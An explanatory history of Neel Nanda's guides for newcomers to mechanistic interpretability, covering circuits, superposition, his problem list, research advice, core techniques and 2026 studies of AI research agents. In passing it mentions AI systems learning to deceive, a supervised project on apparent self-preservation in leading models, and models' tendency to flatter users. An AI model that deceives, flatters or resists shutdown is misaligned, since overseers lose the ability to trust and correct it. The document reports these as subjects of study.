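# How Neel Nanda's guide to starting in mechanistic interpretability changed, 2022–2025

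## The guide, its author and its versions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network works by examining its weights, which are fixed once training ends, and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The field exists because nobody writes the program that a trained network runs. Developers write only the training procedure that produces the weights. Interviewing Neel Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin used Nanda's own terms to say that people "grow" AI models rather than design them.

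Nanda has written guides for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability since 2022. The main one, "Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability", appeared on 25 December 2022, and a much longer successor followed in September 2025. The differences between the two are some evidence of how the field's priorities changed, but they also reflect changes in Nanda's own views.

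Nanda studied mathematics at Cambridge, did several research internships, and then worked with Chris Olah at the AI company Anthropic on the internals of transformers. When he recorded an interview for the podcast AXRP, he was working independently, writing teaching material, and about to join DeepMind. By December 2024 he led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, according to the notes to the podcast episode *Neel Nanda* (2024).

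### Transformers, circuits and superposition

The guides are about the transformer, the design behind modern language models. These models take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. At each token's position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that learners often practise on, the list has 768 entries. The model is a stack of layers, whose components read from the list, compute something and add their result back. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, never the reverse. MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process the information at each position separately.

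*How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a tutorial that was online by late January 2023, gives a small example of what researchers do with all this. GPT-2 Small continues the text "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex" with "Hart". To find where the model holds the surname, the tutorial runs a second text in which the surname is Carroll and saves the activations. It then reruns the original text, but halfway through the layers, at the position of "Hart", it overwrites the residual stream with the saved activations. The model now predicts "Carroll", so the activations at that position carried the surname. Repeating the swap at every layer and position maps where the information travels.

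In a smaller, two-layer model, the map is clear enough to suggest a mechanism. One attention head in the first layer records, at the position of "Hart", that the preceding word was "Alex". A head in the second layer, working at the final "Alex", finds the position with that record and copies "Hart" forward. Together the two heads form a circuit, a small part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. The tutorial's author was fairly certain of this pair and suspected that another head supplied a second route to the same answer, but confirming this second route would have needed more experiments.

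In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda acknowledged that "circuit" is a fuzzy term. He explained it in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is Python code". A circuit computes later features from earlier ones. A common hypothesis, which Nanda set out at length, is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. A later layer could then read the feature by measuring how far the activations point in that direction.

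A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but a model may have to tell apart 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary before it represents anything more interesting. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Nanda gave a small calculation to show why this can be useful. In his example, two features each occur independently in 1% of inputs and share one direction, with positive values for the first and negative values for the second. Exactly one of them is present about 2% of the time (2 × 0.01 × 0.99), and the scheme then works perfectly. They interfere only when both are present, which happens 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). The network saves a dimension and very rarely makes an error. But superposition makes the researcher's work harder, because once the directions outnumber the dimensions,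 infinitely many combinations of features add up to the same activations, and the activations alone don't show which combination is right.

### What reverse engineering was for

In 2022, Nanda usually compared mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering software. A compiled program is a file of machine instructions that almost nobody can read, and a reverse engineer tries to recover its source code. Nanda wanted to do the same to a trained network, and told AXRP that he held himself to the "extremely high standard" of knowing which algorithms the network runs between input and output. He saw the core of the field as understanding a single trained network, even if that took a lot of time and effort. The full form of this goal is ambitious reverse engineering, which aims to explain all or most of a model's computation in terms a human can follow.

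Nanda's reason was mostly safety, although he also said that the work is "just really fun" and that this mattered quite a lot. He expected AI systems to reach or exceed human level, and thought it might be hard to tell whether such a system behaved well because its goals were good or because it had learned to deceive. He thought interpretability could be useful to varying degrees. If a large team could spend two years searching one system for signs of misalignment, that would be "reasonably useful, not incredibly useful". A method that gave a reasonable answer about deception in a day would be better, and automated checks that other safety researchers could run on their own techniques would be better still. His glossary also includes "enumerative safety", an approach he calls "ambitious", which means understanding every feature in a model and checking the list for undesirable behaviour.

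Nanda's main evidence that work on tiny models could support such hopes was the kind of circuit in the Alex Hart example. He and his colleagues had found it in two-layer models and then in every transformer they examined, the largest of which had about 13 billion parameters (individual weights), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. When asked whether such findings would carry over to far more capable systems, he said that he was confused about that too and that the field had little data.

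### The documents and their dates

Nanda's index page, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives posting dates for most of the early documents. Eleven entries, including video walkthroughs of papers and an annotated reading list, are dated between 14 October 2022 and 31 January 2023, so the main guide appeared while Nanda was posting a lot of other teaching material. The index does not record revisions or date the problem list, Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong that begins with the main guide.

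| Date | Document |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2022 | The prerequisites guide, by Nanda and Jess Smith |
| 21 December 2022 | The explainer and glossary |
| 25 December 2022 | The main guide, "Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability" |
| From 28 December 2022 | The problem list |
| 31 January 2023 | The "Quickstart" version, for a weekend's work |
| 2023, February or later | Revised text of the main guide |
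| July 2024 | Nanda's note on the problem list |
| 2 September 2025 | Last update of the new guide, "How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher" |
| 1 December 2025 | Nanda's note on the new guide |

### The prerequisites guide and its rewritten exercise

The first document in the table, *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, was partly meant to reassure readers. Nanda and Smith wrote that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required" to get into AI research, and they kept their list of prerequisites short. For mathematics, they listed linear algebra, basic probability, and enough calculus to see that backpropagation, the method for working out how each weight should change in training, is the chain rule applied to many variables at once.

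Linear algebra got the most detail, especially the idea that a vector space has no natural set of axes. In the comments under the LessWrong copy of Nanda and Smith, Nanda explained that when a layer reads a feature, it in effect projects the residual stream onto one direction and ignores everything at right angles to it. Someone who thinks only in fixed coordinates will struggle to follow that.

For coding, the guide lists Python, roughly the first third of a set of 100 exercises in the numerical library NumPy, and the basics of PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks. Nanda and Smith's sternest warning is about tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of axes. If you multiply and rearrange them without two tools, einops and einsum, they write, you "will hurt yourself". The last item is the transformer itself, because an interpretability researcher, unlike many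 people in machine learning, cannot treat the model as a black box.

Two copies of this guide differ in that last item. In the older text, on the EA Forum, Nanda and Smith ask the reader to code and train a tiny GPT-2, an exercise they call "good (but hard)". They link to sample training scripts and suggest borrowing from EasyTransformer, Nanda's software library for inspecting and editing the activations of language models, which he later renamed TransformerLens. In the later text, on Nanda's website and on LessWrong, the reader watches Nanda's video tutorials and fills in a template notebook, without copying and pasting, while built-in tests check the code. The older copy ends by referring readers to Nanda's list of favourite papers. The later one refers them to the main guide instead, and a new line at the top recommends that guide as a better place to start. Because it mentions the main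 guide, the later text must date from after 25 December 2022. Almost everything else is the same, including the claim that whoever completes the exercise will "basically fully understand the transformer architecture".

Two copies of the guide directly show only one revision. One difference is that the new wording no longer asks the reader to train the model. A reader had quoted the old exercise in a comment and reported that its links no longer worked. Nanda replied that he had not looked at that part in a while and had "updated it a bit", and that he had since made his own tutorial, which was better for interpretability in his "extremely biased opinion". His reply suggests that he made the change because of the dead links and his new tutorial, not because he thought interpretability researchers needed to know less about training.

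Readers' comments led to other changes too. One reader warned against a Python course and suggested alternatives. Nanda replied that he had learned Python about ten years earlier and had no idea which sources were good, and he edited the guide accordingly. He later posted a copy on the EA Forum at another reader's prompting. That copy, the older of the two texts, already includes the suggested books, so it differs slightly from the version he and Smith published in October 2022.

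### The weekend version

Nanda wrote the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, a condensed version of the main guide, for a hackathon run by Apart Research. It reverses the usual order of study. Participants watch a one-hour video on transformers, skim the TransformerLens demonstration, copy it into a free online notebook, pick a problem from the problem list and begin. They study afterwards, whenever they get stuck. In this version, Nanda recommends implementing GPT-2 from scratch, which he thought would take two to eight hours on top of a 90-minute video, but no longer requires it before going further.

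He justified the haste by saying that the field was young and had "a lot of low-hanging fruit", and that a beginner could get somewhere with a small model that someone else had trained. But he expected participants to make headway only on problems graded A, and perhaps B, for difficulty in the problem list. For people who wanted to write little code, he suggested reading the texts that most strongly activate a given neuron and guessing what the neuron represents. He thought small networks trained on an artificial task, where the researcher knows the right answer in advance, were the most likely to yield a complete explanation. He told participants who worked on small language models not to expect to finish anything.

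### Dating the 2023 revision

The main guide is still dated December 2022, but Nanda must have edited it later. In a passage on choosing a model, he calls GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and LLaMA 7B the largest models that are reasonable for a beginner to attempt, and Meta did not release LLaMA until February 2023.

The revision probably changed much more than one sentence. In the current text, Nanda describes the whole section on fundamentals as "in large part an annotated guide" to a set of tutorials by Callum McDougall, whose exercises later formed the interpretability chapters of the ARENA course. The Quickstart, a summary of the same guide from January 2023, does not mention McDougall. It relies on Nanda's own videos, notebook and demonstrations for learning about transformers and the software. It would be odd for a summary to omit the tutorials if the section was already based on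 them, so it is more likely that they replaced Nanda's material some time after January.

Weaker evidence comes from *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, which directs readers new to transformers to "Step 2 (6)" of Nanda's guide. The present guide covers transformers in step 2 but has only four steps. The 6 may be left over from an earlier numbering, or it may refer to something else. Nanda also mentions asking ChatGPT for help with plotting code, but this does not help distinguish the versions, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before either one.

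The latest possible date for the revision is harder to establish. Nanda does not mention Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023 and which also came in a 7-billion-parameter size. This suggests that he revised the guide in the first half of that year, but the omission is weak evidence, and he may have edited the text more than once. Some stored copies of the revised guide also lack most of the lines that begin with "Resource". Those lines contain links, which programs that extract text from web pages often drop, so the gaps are not evidence of further editing.

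Without an early copy, a line-by-line comparison with the December 2022 wording is impossible, but the Quickstart is a partial substitute. In both the Quickstart and the revised guide, Nanda advises readers to work in an online notebook, start from the code of the TransformerLens demonstrations and choose problems of grade A or B, so he was already giving this advice by January 2023.

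## What the 2022–2023 guide told newcomers to learn and work on

Nanda opened the main guide by apologising that it "mostly links to resources I've made". He explained that the field was small and young and that few people were writing teaching material for it. The guide recommends his prerequisites guide, GPT-2 notebook, TransformerLens, glossary, reading list and problem list. The main exception is McDougall's tutorials, and even those teach TransformerLens. The guide is therefore good evidence of what Nanda thought a beginner needed, but weaker evidence of what other researchers thought.

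### The four fundamentals

The first half of the guide has four steps, each with a test for deciding when to move on. Readers who can already pass a step's test can skip that step. The guide gives no time estimates, but Nanda offered rough guesses when a commenter asked for them.

| Step | Test of success | Nanda's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning basics | Write and train a small network that recognises handwritten digits | 10–40 hours |
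| Transformers | Write GPT-2 in a template notebook, without copying and pasting | 10–20 hours |
| Tools | Work through McDougall's tutorial and understand 80% of the solutions | 10–20 hours |
| Concepts (optional) | Read the whole glossary and follow the gist of most of it | 5–20 hours |

The total is 35 to 100 hours, or one to two and a half weeks of full-time work. Nanda said he was "extremely uncertain" about these numbers and did not want them in the guide, because people who believed a step should take under 20 hours might feel bad if it took them 60.

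Nanda deliberately made the first test easy. It uses digits from MNIST, a collection of small images that many people use for their first machine learning exercise. He wanted readers to know enough to keep learning, and advised them to move on to interpretability when in doubt and come back to the basics when they noticed a gap.

For the second step, Nanda wanted readers to know what each parameter and activation in a transformer means, and to have some sense of which algorithms a transformer can and cannot carry out. The exercise for this step is the same one he put in the revised prerequisites guide.

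The third step was to learn to run experiments with TransformerLens. Nanda also recommended learning to plot data well. He described his research as running an experiment, plotting the results, staring at them, being confused, forming more hypotheses and starting again. The fourth step relied on his glossary of about 33,000 words. He asked only that readers have a rough idea of what 80% of its sections covered and why they might return to them.

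### Three routes into research

For readers who had learned the fundamentals, Nanda offered three routes and told them to take whichever appealed. If they were stuck after several weeks, he advised trying another for a few days.

Nanda's default advice was to build on a paper. The reader would load the model that the paper studied and check its claims while reading, looking for suspicious claims and places where each technique might break. A good next step was to test whether the findings held in other models. He saw no sharp boundary between such reading and original research, because a simple experiment on a small model takes minutes, while one in ordinary machine learning can take hours or days. For the same reason, he thought learners should spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting with models.

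The second route was to work on a problem from the problem list, which Nanda considered a less gentle start. He suggested picking five favourites, trying each for a day or two, and then choosing one. He said the goal of a first project should be "learning and having fun, rather than doing important research", since important research is very hard without a mentor. The third route was to read around the field. Here too he wanted readers to write code, study a few papers closely instead of skimming many, and produce something at the end, such as a blog post or a talk to friends.

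Most of his practical advice was about working quickly. He told beginners to start with rough experiments, like those of a weekend hackathon, and not to spend days or weeks on infrastructure or a polished proposal. He recommended models ranging from a single layer to about 2 billion parameters, and nothing above 7 billion. His reasons for this limit were practical. A model that doesn't fit on one GPU is troublesome to run, and small models let a researcher try more ideas in the same time.

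But Nanda warned that the most common mistake he saw among junior researchers was devising an elaborate explanation for something that had a simple one. He told them to try to refute their own explanations, first by checking whether a mechanism already known from tiny models was enough. In the Alex Hart example, someone might conclude that GPT-2 Small keeps track of the people in a story, when it could just be copying whatever word followed "Alex" the last time. If they replaced "Hart" with a random word and the model then predicted that word, copying would be enough to explain the behaviour.

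In the problem list, he explained how to make such tests more precise. To study how a model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the researcher compares that prompt with one about the Colosseum in Rome and measures the difference between the model's scores for "Paris" and "Rome". This cancels out anything that raises both scores equally, such as a general tendency to predict European capitals, and better isolates the model's knowledge of the landmark.

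### The problem list

The problem list has an introduction followed by posts on nine categories of problem. In each post, Nanda explained why he thought the area mattered and gave advice on working in it. He starred the problems that most excited him.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Toy language models, with one to four layers | How does one neuron in a one-layer model work, down to its weights? |
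| Circuits in real language models | Does GPT-Neo Small work out who received an object in the same way as GPT-2 Small? |
| Algorithmic tasks | How does a one-layer model add five-digit numbers? |
| Superposition | Does GPT-2 reserve separate dimensions for a token's position in the text? |
| Training dynamics | Why does a model learn each digit of five-digit addition in a separate jump? |
| Techniques, tools and automation | Which kinds of attention head have backups? |
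| Image models | Do later layers contain families of similar neurons, as early layers do? |
| Reinforcement learning | Why do some tiny agents pursue the wrong goal when their environment changes slightly? |
| Features in language models | Which complex concepts do neurons in the middle layers represent? |

Nanda also rated the problems for difficulty. He expected an A problem to take a beginner a few days to two weeks after some preparation, and a B problem at least several weeks. A C problem could fill an internship of two or three months, and he advised beginners against it. D problems were ambitious ideas that somebody would first have to turn into a project. Some problems had a range, such as B–C, because they came in easier and harder versions. He called these ratings very rough guesses.

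The problem about five-digit addition builds on Nanda's own research. He had trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The sums wrap around like hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. He trained the network on a third of the possible sums, which it at first memorised. After much more training on the same sums, it suddenly began to get the others right, a phenomenon called grokking.

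To find out how, Nanda looked at the numbers that the network used to represent its inputs. They had a periodic pattern, so he broke them down into sine and cosine waves and found that only a few frequencies mattered. The network turned each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113, and then combined the two angles with a standard identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

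Because angles wrap round a circle, the network gets the remainder without a separate step. Nanda then deleted everything in the network that should not have mattered if this explanation was right, and performance sometimes improved. He also found that the change had been gradual. The network built up the angle-based method while it still relied on memory, and it answered new sums well only once the memorisation had faded.

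Five-digit addition is a natural next case. Each digit of the sum wraps round at ten, though the whole sum doesn't, and the model also has to carry from one column to the next. One problem on the list is to find out whether the model's algorithm is related to the one for modular addition.

The problem about backup heads comes from research on GPT-2 Small, a real language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model predicts "Mary". Other researchers had traced this behaviour to a circuit of about 25 attention heads, some of which copy the right name to the output. But when they deleted one important head, a later head changed its behaviour and took over much of the deleted head's function.

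This matters because deleting a component is a standard way to measure its importance. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the score for "Mary", and after its deletion a backup adds 2. The score falls by only 1, so the head looks a third as important as it is. Nanda asked whether other kinds of head have backups too, including the induction heads that do the copying in the Alex Hart example. Another problem was to find out whether backups are caused by dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step and so might favour models that have them. GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, was trained without dropout, so finding backups there would count against this explanation.

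Nanda was also "extremely excited" about neurons in very small models. In a one-layer model, nothing comes between a neuron and the output, so its weights show directly which next tokens it makes more likely. For example, he suggested looking for a neuron that makes "sundae" more likely after "ice cream". At the time, he knew of no published example of a fully understood neuron in any transformer.

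Even this starting point could be confusing. One reader loaded one of the 12 small models that Nanda trained for these problems, then wrote to him feeling "a bit lost", because without a particular task to study they had nothing obvious to measure. Nanda suggested reading the texts that most strongly activate each neuron until they found a pattern.

### The bet on small models

Much of the list assumed that understanding small models and single circuits would help researchers understand large ones. Nanda himself raised the objection that the real goal was to understand models like GPT-3, not toy models. His first answer was that some circuits might recur at every scale, as induction heads had in every model he and his colleagues examined. Knowing about induction heads had already helped researchers work out the larger circuit in the John and Mary example.

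His second answer was that toy models could teach researchers how to reverse engineer models in general. He was less sure of this, since some techniques that worked well in toy models seemed to work less well in larger ones. His "personal guess" was that enough of what researchers learned would carry over to larger models to justify a lot of exploration, as long as they kept testing whether it did. He added that he would learn important things from being proved wrong.

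In a 2023 talk, Nanda gave another reason to study single circuits, one that holds even if they don't recur in larger models. Researchers need faster methods that work at scale, but such methods can easily give convincing wrong answers. A circuit already worked out by hand can serve as a test case for them. The backup heads are an example, because researchers had to know the circuit well before they could see that deletion was misleading. Nanda wanted at least 20 such cases and thought the field had about five.

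The list is an imperfect guide to his priorities, however, because he deliberately chose concrete problems on which beginners could make progress. He wrote that many other important directions were less concrete, so a topic's absence doesn't show that he thought it unimportant.

### Who worked on the problems

Jay Bailey collected the problems in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, where people could sort them by difficulty, sign up for one or record finished work. A contributor called Kunvar made a version with filters, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and signed up for five of the superposition problems.

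In July 2023, someone opened a small play-money prediction market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). Despite its title, the market counted any problem with recorded work, solved or not. According to its description, only 12 of the 200 problems (6%) had existing work at the time. Traders predicted the share would reach 23%.

Bailey's spreadsheet roughly supports the count of 12. In a copy with sign-ups as late as May 2025, 18 of the first 98 problems have existing work listed, and two more entries are ambiguous. For five of those 18, the work dates from October 2023 or later, which leaves 13 that could have been listed when the market opened, although most of them are undated. Some entries are also tentative. One contributor describes a project as a partial solution, and another says only that a paper "may tackle" the problem.

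The recorded work is mostly on the easier and more artificial problems. Seven of the 13 problems with a plain A rating have existing work, compared with 11 of the other 85. Ten of the 18 problems with existing work are algorithmic tasks, including five-digit addition, even though Nanda had described this category as easier but "less useful". None of the 23 problems on toy language models has recorded work, despite his enthusiasm for their neurons. Someone looked for backups among the earlier heads in the John and Mary circuit, but no work is recorded yet on the follow-up question of whether backups have a general pattern.

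These figures probably understate how much people used the list, since the spreadsheet includes only what they chose to report. Interest continued after Nanda stopped recommending the list, with five of the dated sign-ups coming after July 2024.

Other evidence of use comes from SERI MATS, now called MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers in which Nanda supervises a group. Before its summer 2023 cohort, a critic published *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, which mainly argued that the programme should teach more philosophy of science and research strategy. The critic also doubted that "manual" interpretability, in which people work out a model's mechanisms by hand, was still worth much effort, and preferred automated methods and methods that treat the model as a black box.

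One commenter had just spent a weekend building a system in which ChatGPT interpreted neurons. It found meaningful correlations for only one or two neurons in 50, and the commenter concluded that the field needed much better theory before it could automate the work. The commenter conceded that manual work was still somewhat useful for grounding theories of neural networks, but argued that researchers should choose experiments that test a particular theory's predictions, rather than pick problems at "random" on the grounds that somebody will have to solve them all eventually.

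Another commenter replied that trainees' projects were "very often taken from Neel's concrete open problems" and were often meant to build skill. The commenter added that people in older sciences spend years practising on toy problems that no serious researcher would work on. The account of trainees' projects was one person's impression, without numbers, but it fits the pattern in Bailey's spreadsheet and Nanda's advice that a first project should be for learning. If it is right, the popularity of a problem on the list is weak evidence of how important experienced researchers thought it was.

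The critic was not persuaded. The reply depended on the assumption that problems from Nanda's list were easier than experiments that test a theory, and the critic wasn't sure anyone had checked. Some problems might also give a trainee practice while testing a theory.

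## How the 2025 guide says to learn research

Trainees who took projects from the problem list were often practising, and in the 2025 guide Nanda made practice a separate stage. He advised newcomers to learn the minimum they needed, spend a few weeks on projects they expected to throw away, and only then consider whether a project was worth doing.

### The three stages

The first stage lasts at most a month, or about 200 hours of full-time work. The reader writes a small transformer, works through selected chapters of ARENA, learns one software library and gets a rough sense of the literature. Readers now move on when the month is up, rather than when they pass a test as in the earlier guide, because Nanda doesn't expect anyone to feel finished. He had often seen people from academia spend months reading before they wrote any code. He suggests skimming most papers and studying at least one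 closely enough to explain why it exists.

The second stage is two to four weeks of projects lasting one to five days each. If the reader learns nothing in two hours, they should change their approach, and after two or three dead ends they can drop the problem. Nanda wrote that he often spends more than half of a project working out what is going on, so a beginner without a plan is not doing badly. At the end of each project, the reader spends at least an hour going over what worked and what didn't.

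In the third stage, projects run in sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint, the researcher switches projects by default and continues only if the current one is going very well. Nanda expected most early projects to fail, and the rule keeps people from spending months on their first ambitious idea. If the researcher decides to continue after several sprints, the project becomes a long one.

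He also wanted more scepticism at this stage, above all towards exciting results. He argued that false results look exciting more often than true ones. If half of a beginner's 200 results are true, and 10% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones look exciting, there will be 10 exciting true results and 30 exciting false ones. An exciting result would then have only a one in four chance of being true.

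In the comments, a reader asked whether someone should spend hours, days or weeks on a "Stage 0" of choosing between interpretability and other safety research. Nanda replied that trying the basics was one of the best ways to choose. Many applicants to his MATS group are new to the field and spend a weekend on a small project. He expected them to learn more from this about whether the work suited them than they would from reading papers. He thought it helped less if someone mainly wanted to know which research would do the most good.

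### Fast skills before slow ones

Nanda reasons that people learn by doing something and seeing how it turned out, so they learn fastest when the results come soonest. He therefore ordered research skills by how long their results take.

| Time to feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
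| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to give up on a direction; spotting bad ideas without trying them |
| Months | Having good research ideas |

Beginners who start by looking for a great idea may wait months to learn whether it was good, while those who run small experiments get answers several times a day. Small projects still need an idea, so Nanda told newcomers to "cheat" by extending a published paper or asking a mentor for a problem.

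He called the slowest skill the core of "research taste", the intuitions that let experienced researchers come up with ideas and predict which ones will work. He advised beginners to ignore it for a while, and warned that novices often become confident in their ideas well before they learn to doubt the bad ones. Another reader asked how a beginner could tell in advance whether a question broke new ground or had an obvious answer. Nanda replied that this was a matter of taste and recommended "just not caring" at first.

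For the third stage, he suggested exercises to shorten the wait, and credited them partly to Chris Olah. Before a meeting, the trainee writes down what they expect the mentor to say, then asks about anything that surprises them. Someone without a mentor can read a paper's introduction, guess the methods and results, and read on to check. These exercises teach a trainee to agree with a mentor or a paper, so they are only as good as that mentor or paper. Nanda wrote that many mentors have poor taste and that many papers are misleading or false.

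### Four techniques and an exercise

Nanda called four techniques essential and wanted readers to be able to code each of them on a simple model such as GPT-2 Small, with help if necessary.

Activation patching is the swap of saved activations in the Alex Hart example. Researchers can express its effect as a fraction. Suppose the score for "Carroll" minus the score for "Hart" is −4 on the original text and +4 on the second text. If swapping one activation moves this difference from −4 to +2, that activation accounts for six of the eight points between the two texts, or 75%.

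A linear probe tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. The researcher might collect the activations *x* for many true and false statements, then fit a direction *w* and a constant *b* so that

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new statements, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Patching can help to check that.

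A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo superposition by breaking activations into many features, few of which are active at once. It turns an activation *x* into a much longer list *f*, then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *E* and *D* are grids of weights, and each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. In the standard form, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

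‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises active features, with *λ* setting the balance. Training also has to limit the length of *D*'s columns, or the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking *f* and enlarging *D*. Many combinations of features would fit the same activations. The penalty favours one with few active features, but these may not be the features the model uses. Nanda asked readers only to use SAEs that other people had trained.

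To find out what one of these features means, a researcher runs a large collection of text through the model and reads the passages on which the feature is most active. The same method works for neurons, and Nanda had already recommended it in the weekend guide. It can mislead when a neuron responds to several things but the passages that activate it most show only one of them, so it helps to also read some passages that activate it less.

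Nanda listed steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, as merely nice to have, but he built an exercise around it. The reader has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2 Small, and saves the residual stream at a middle layer. If *h*ᵢ is the saved activation for one prompt, the steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

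*v* = (1/32) Σ *h*ᵢ(happy) − (1/32) Σ *h*ᵢ(sad)

Anything the two sets of prompts share, such as being in English, roughly cancels out. While GPT-2 writes, the reader adds *αv* to the residual stream at that layer, where *α* sets the strength. Another language model then rates how happy the text seems, and the ratings should rise. Nanda advised readers to leave out each prompt's first token, whose activations are often abnormal, and to try many values of *α*.

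Elsewhere in the guide, he set a harder test by saying that a steering vector is useful only if it works better than changing the prompt. He also described a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge, which supposedly relied on a meaningful direction. Later researchers found that a random vector of the same large size worked just as well. A reader could run both checks here by comparing the steering vector with a random vector and with a prompt that asks for cheerful text.

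### Larger models and simpler methods

The exercises still used GPT-2 Small, but for research Nanda now recommended Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models can hold a conversation and write out their reasoning before they answer. They also create a new risk, because if the researcher marks up the conversation in the wrong format, the model may get only slightly worse, which is hard to notice and can spoil the results.

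Nanda still recommended TransformerLens for models with up to about 9 billion parameters. For larger models he suggested nnsight, a library whose developers also host some models for remote use. These include a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, nearly 60 times the limit he had set in the earlier guide.

He also told readers not to limit themselves to studying a model's internals. Often the right first step is to talk to the model, vary the prompt and read its written reasoning. A researcher can also write the start of the model's answer and see how it continues. A project Nanda had supervised on apparent self-preservation in leading models began with such methods and never needed more complex ones. But he cautioned that written reasoning is more like a scratchpad, which the model can use or ignore, than a record of its thinking.

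A reader asked whether "mechanistic" work still had to show causation, for example by steering a model with a direction rather than just finding the direction. Nanda replied that the definition had "somewhat drifted" and that he treated it as two separate questions whether work uses a model's internals and whether it is rigorous. He cared about both and saw causal experiments as one strong form of rigour.

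### Mentors, write-ups and jobs

Much of the guide is about working with other people. When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. A mentor can supply the first ideas, point out flaws and press a trainee to abandon a failing project. He advised looking for a mentor by writing to the first author of a paper, who usually has more time than the senior author listed last, and starting with a small request. He told 80,000 Hours that he encouraged anyone thinking of emailing him to email someone else. His standard reply to requests for mentorship is to suggest applying to MATS.

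Nanda called public work a newcomer's best credential, whether it was done in a prestigious PhD programme or alone. He suggested building a write-up around one to three claims and starting with the summary, since many people read nothing else. He also thought people overestimate the standard for a workshop paper.

Nanda has no PhD and thinks his career would have been far less successful if he had tried to get one. He grants that a doctorate offers unusual freedom, but it can take four to six years, and he thinks the choice of supervisor or manager matters more than the choice between university and industry.

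Nanda's course prepares people for independent research better than for most industry jobs, which demand more engineering. Weak engineering was one of the most common reasons his team turned down promising researchers. One commenter agreed with Nanda's advice that beginners should avoid projects that need a lot of computing power, but pointed out that employers value experience training models on several GPUs at once.

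### Language models as tutors and coders

By 2025 Nanda wanted newcomers to use language models at every stage, not just for writing plotting code. He advised them to give a model a paper, ask it for exercises, and explain the paper back to it for criticism. Because models tend to flatter, he suggested pretending that someone else had written the explanation. For facts that matter, he recommended asking a second model to find errors in the first one's answer.

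Nanda advised people doing the ARENA exercises to write the code themselves and use a language model only as a tutor. In research, he thought it was a mistake not to make models a core part of coding, but if a model had written most of the code for a key experiment, he recommended rewriting it by hand before publication. As evidence that models help, he said one group of his MATS trainees had been strikingly better than the group six months earlier, and he attributed much of the difference to better models. He gave no measurements, and the later trainees may have been stronger anyway.

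Nanda wrote that models "struggle to beat experts" but often beat novices, and told 80,000 Hours to think of them as "a bunch of not-very-competent interns". He expected this part of the guide to go out of date quickly.

### The advice on AI a year later

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared AI agents with experienced safety researchers. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one fault in a small open model, such as a tendency to agree with users' mistakes. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the human researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average.

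The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly luck. But Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well, so expert guidance made no visible difference even when the agents could improve on it.

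For this kind of work, Nanda's remark about experts is out of date. The work also gives very fast feedback, since every attempt ends in a score. Choosing between research ideas is at the slow end of his table, and models did worse at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten safety researchers score AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. *TASTE* kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing.

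Human taste was not very consistent either. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about as often as by chance. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used little text and no web search. The ten-minute figure matches the schedule, which allowed 150 minutes of reading and discussion for every 15 proposals. Fable 5's score also rose from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, so Baig and colleagues may have underestimated what models can do with more resources.

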